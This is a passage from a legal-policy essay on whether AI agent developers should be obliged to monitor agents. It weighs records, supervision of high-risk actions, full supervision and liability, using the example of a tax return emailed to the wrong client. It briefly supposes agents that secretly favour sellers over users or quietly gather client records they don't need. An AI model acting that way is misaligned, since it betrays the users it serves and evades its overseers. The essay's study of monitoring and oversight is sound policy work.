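The best argument for an implied duty to read the records is that companies must take "reasonable measures" to ensure that their agents comply. It is hard to see how a company could ensure that its agents followed users' directions without ever looking at what they did. But a company could claim that thorough testing before release was enough. A useful amendment would settle the question by adding an express duty to review the records regularly, like HIPAA's.

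Reading the records might not explain an agent's behaviour. Goodman observes that there is not yet a reliable way to explain what an agent did and why. Where several agents interact, she adds, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to the agent responsible. She also notes that a plausible but mistaken guess about what a user wanted may be hard to distinguish from deliberate favouritism. An agent that buys a more expensive brand may have misjudged the user's taste, or it may be serving the seller. Records from many users would help, because honest mistakes should not consistently favour one seller.

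The Act also doesn't match the four-premise argument very well. Its duties fall on whoever operates or offers the agent, so they would cover OpenAI for Operator and the start-up for its shopping assistant, but not the developer whose model the start-up uses. The duties of loyalty and care mostly protect the user. The draft leaves harm to others to an interagency working group, which would develop proposals about harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but not about harm to individuals like the keyboard buyer.

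Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent's actions legally bind the user, or who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authorisation. For example, if someone asks an agent to book a good hotel in New York and it books one that costs much more than she expected, the bill would not determine who has to pay.

### Objections to a duty

Monitoring can expose people's private affairs. Suppose a woman uses an agent to prepare to leave an abusive partner. It opens a bank account, moves money and books a hotel, all of which a monitor might reasonably flag. If an employee reads the alert, a stranger learns of her plans, and if the alert goes to an account the couple shares, her partner may learn of them too. Supporters of a duty can reply that the developer's computers already process this text to run the agent. Software can check an action without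 storing it, and can check with the user who gave the instruction before involving staff. That answers much of the objection, but a company that must monitor will hold more records of suspicious activity, which courts and police can demand. A duty should therefore limit how long companies keep these records and who may see them.

Another objection is that developers don't know what the user or deployer authorised. A lawyer's agent that sends documents to the other side in a lawsuit may be leaking secrets or carrying out a court's order, and the developer can't tell which from the email. The lawyer can, so the developer should hold the email and ask her. This works when she knows the answer and pays attention. When another company runs the agent, that company should hold the email, because it set the permissions. The developer could then have a duty only to supply a usable monitor and deal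 with problems it finds across many customers.

False alarms and delays also do harm, and the earlier arithmetic shows how quickly they add up when harmful actions are rare. An agent that waits for approval may lose an auction or miss the deadline for cancelling a hotel booking. A duty could make this worse, because a developer that is liable for every miss but not for false alarms has a reason to block too much. Limiting the duty to actions that are hard to undo would help considerably. A regulator could also require companies to measure both false alarms and misses. The law should excuse a company that used a reasonable monitor but still missed a harmful action.

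Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems. OpenAI's alert of 27 June is useful evidence that the company had a warning, whereas a company with no monitoring would have had no alert. American internet law offers a precedent. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a court found an online service not liable for defamatory material that it had not reviewed. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), another court treated a service as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it had tried to moderate them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services whether or not they moderate.

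A duty to supervise deals with this problem differently, by removing the benefit of ignorance. If the law judges a company by what reasonable monitoring would have found, the company can't defend itself by avoiding the evidence. Lawmakers could also protect companies that report near-misses in good faith. The voluntary reporting system in the Secure AI Development Act, which follows the aviation industry's, might provide some of this protection. It shouldn't cover a company that finds a serious danger and ignores it.

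A duty on developers would miss open models that people run themselves, and strict monitoring of commercial agents might push some people towards those models, including criminals and users who value their privacy. The June draft tries to cover these models by treating a user who runs her own agent as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC. Few hobbyists are likely to register, but a platform could refuse an unregistered agent that used its official interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. A duty that covers only commercial agents would still protect people from those agents' mistakes, and they may be the agents most households use.

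The objection about power is harder to answer. If a few developers must decide which actions look harmful, they gain control over what their users can buy, write and send. They could block lawful purchases that might embarrass them, or treat a competitor's shop as suspicious. Goodman worries that platforms could use agents to control what people do, much as they use recommendations to influence what people see. A monitor that only enforces the user's instructions avoids most of this danger, but a duty to protect outsiders may sometimes require the developer to act against the user's wishes.

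An employee might tell an agent to send her company's files to a journalist because they reveal a crime. A monitor would flag this as a leak, and the employer might want the developer to stop it. The safest general rule is for the monitor to ask her whether she meant to send the files and then follow her answer. Developers should be able to override a user only in narrow cases defined by law, such as a cyberattack, and the user should be able to appeal.

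### One email under four policies

An example illustrates the choice between policies. A small accounting firm uses an agent to answer routine email. Anna Morgan, a client, asks for a copy of her tax return, and the agent mistakenly sends it to another client, Daniel Morgan. The firm's account and both addresses are genuine, and the agent has permission to email clients. Once Daniel has read the return, nobody can undo the disclosure.

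If the law requires only records, the email goes out. The firm can later check the log to see which file the agent sent, to whom and when, then warn Anna and ask Daniel to delete it. But if Daniel ignores the email and nobody reads the log, Anna may never find out. This policy is cheap and easy to enforce, although the log may contain another copy of her private information.

A system that supervises high-risk actions could hold the email while a second model compares the name on the return with the recipient. The accountant would then see a question such as "Send Anna Morgan's tax return to Daniel Morgan?" and would probably notice the mistake. A rule that flagged only emails to new recipients would miss this one, because Daniel is already a client, so the rule should cover confidential attachments sent to anyone outside the firm.

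Hand's formula can show whether such a hold is worthwhile. Suppose that one in 20,000 emails with confidential attachments goes to the wrong person, at an average cost of $50,000. The expected loss is $2.50 per email, and a hold that prevented 80% of the mistakes would save $2.00. If the accountant needs 15 seconds to answer and her time is worth $60 an hour, the hold costs 25 cents. On these figures, omitting the hold would be negligent. If ordinary emails without attachments go astray as often but each mistake costs only $20 on average, a hold saves less than a tenth of a cent per email and still costs 25 cents.

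Supervising everything might catch the mistake earlier, when the agent opened Anna's file while writing to Daniel. It could also find problems that nobody had listed as risky, such as an agent gradually collecting client records it doesn't need. But the monitor would have to examine all the firm's email, and the accountant would probably receive many more questions. If she got used to approving them, she might approve the one about Daniel too, leaving Anna less protected than under the narrower policy.

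Lawmakers could instead make companies pay for the harm and let them choose how to prevent it. Treasury Secretary Bessent's call for AI companies to be liable fits this approach. The case for it is that developers know far more than legislators about how their agents fail. A company that has to pay for misdirected tax returns will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and can change its method when the technology changes. An earlier Senate bill, *To establish legal standards for advanced artificial intelligence products* (2025), has separate sections on developer and deployer liability and also covers "unconscionable" limits on liability.

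In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explains that liability has the advantage over regulation when companies understand the risks better than regulators do. It works less well when the company couldn't afford to pay for the harm, or when it is likely to escape a lawsuit. Both problems apply to Anna's case. A start-up could go bankrupt after a large leak, and Anna can't sue over an email she doesn't know about. Even if she finds out, she may struggle to put a price on the exposure of her finances, and the companies she is suing will hold the best evidence in their logs.

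| Policy | Does the email go out? | What Anna gains | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | Yes | Evidence, if someone notices | Storing private data | Nobody reads the log |
| Supervision of high-risk actions | Probably not, if the list covers it | Her return stays private | Some checks and questions | The list has a gap, or the accountant approves without reading |
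| Supervision of everything | Probably not | Her return stays private, and other misuse may come to light | Many questions, and monitoring of all email | The accountant stops paying attention |
| Liability without a prescribed method | Depends on what the company chose to do | Compensation, if she can prove her case | Lawsuits and insurance | She never learns of the leak, or the company can't pay |

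For this email, the best choice is to supervise high-risk actions and make the responsible company liable. Supervision gives Anna some protection before harm occurs, and liability gives the company a reason to keep improving its list and its monitor. Both depend on records, which the company needs to find its mistakes and Anna needs to prove her claim.

The duty to hold the email should fall on whoever runs the agent's software. If the accounting firm uses a developer's own agent, the developer should have the duty. If it uses a start-up's agent, the start-up should have the duty, and the developer should have to provide a suitable monitor and respond when it learns that its model is confusing clients with similar names. If the firm runs an open model on its own server, only the firm can hold the email.
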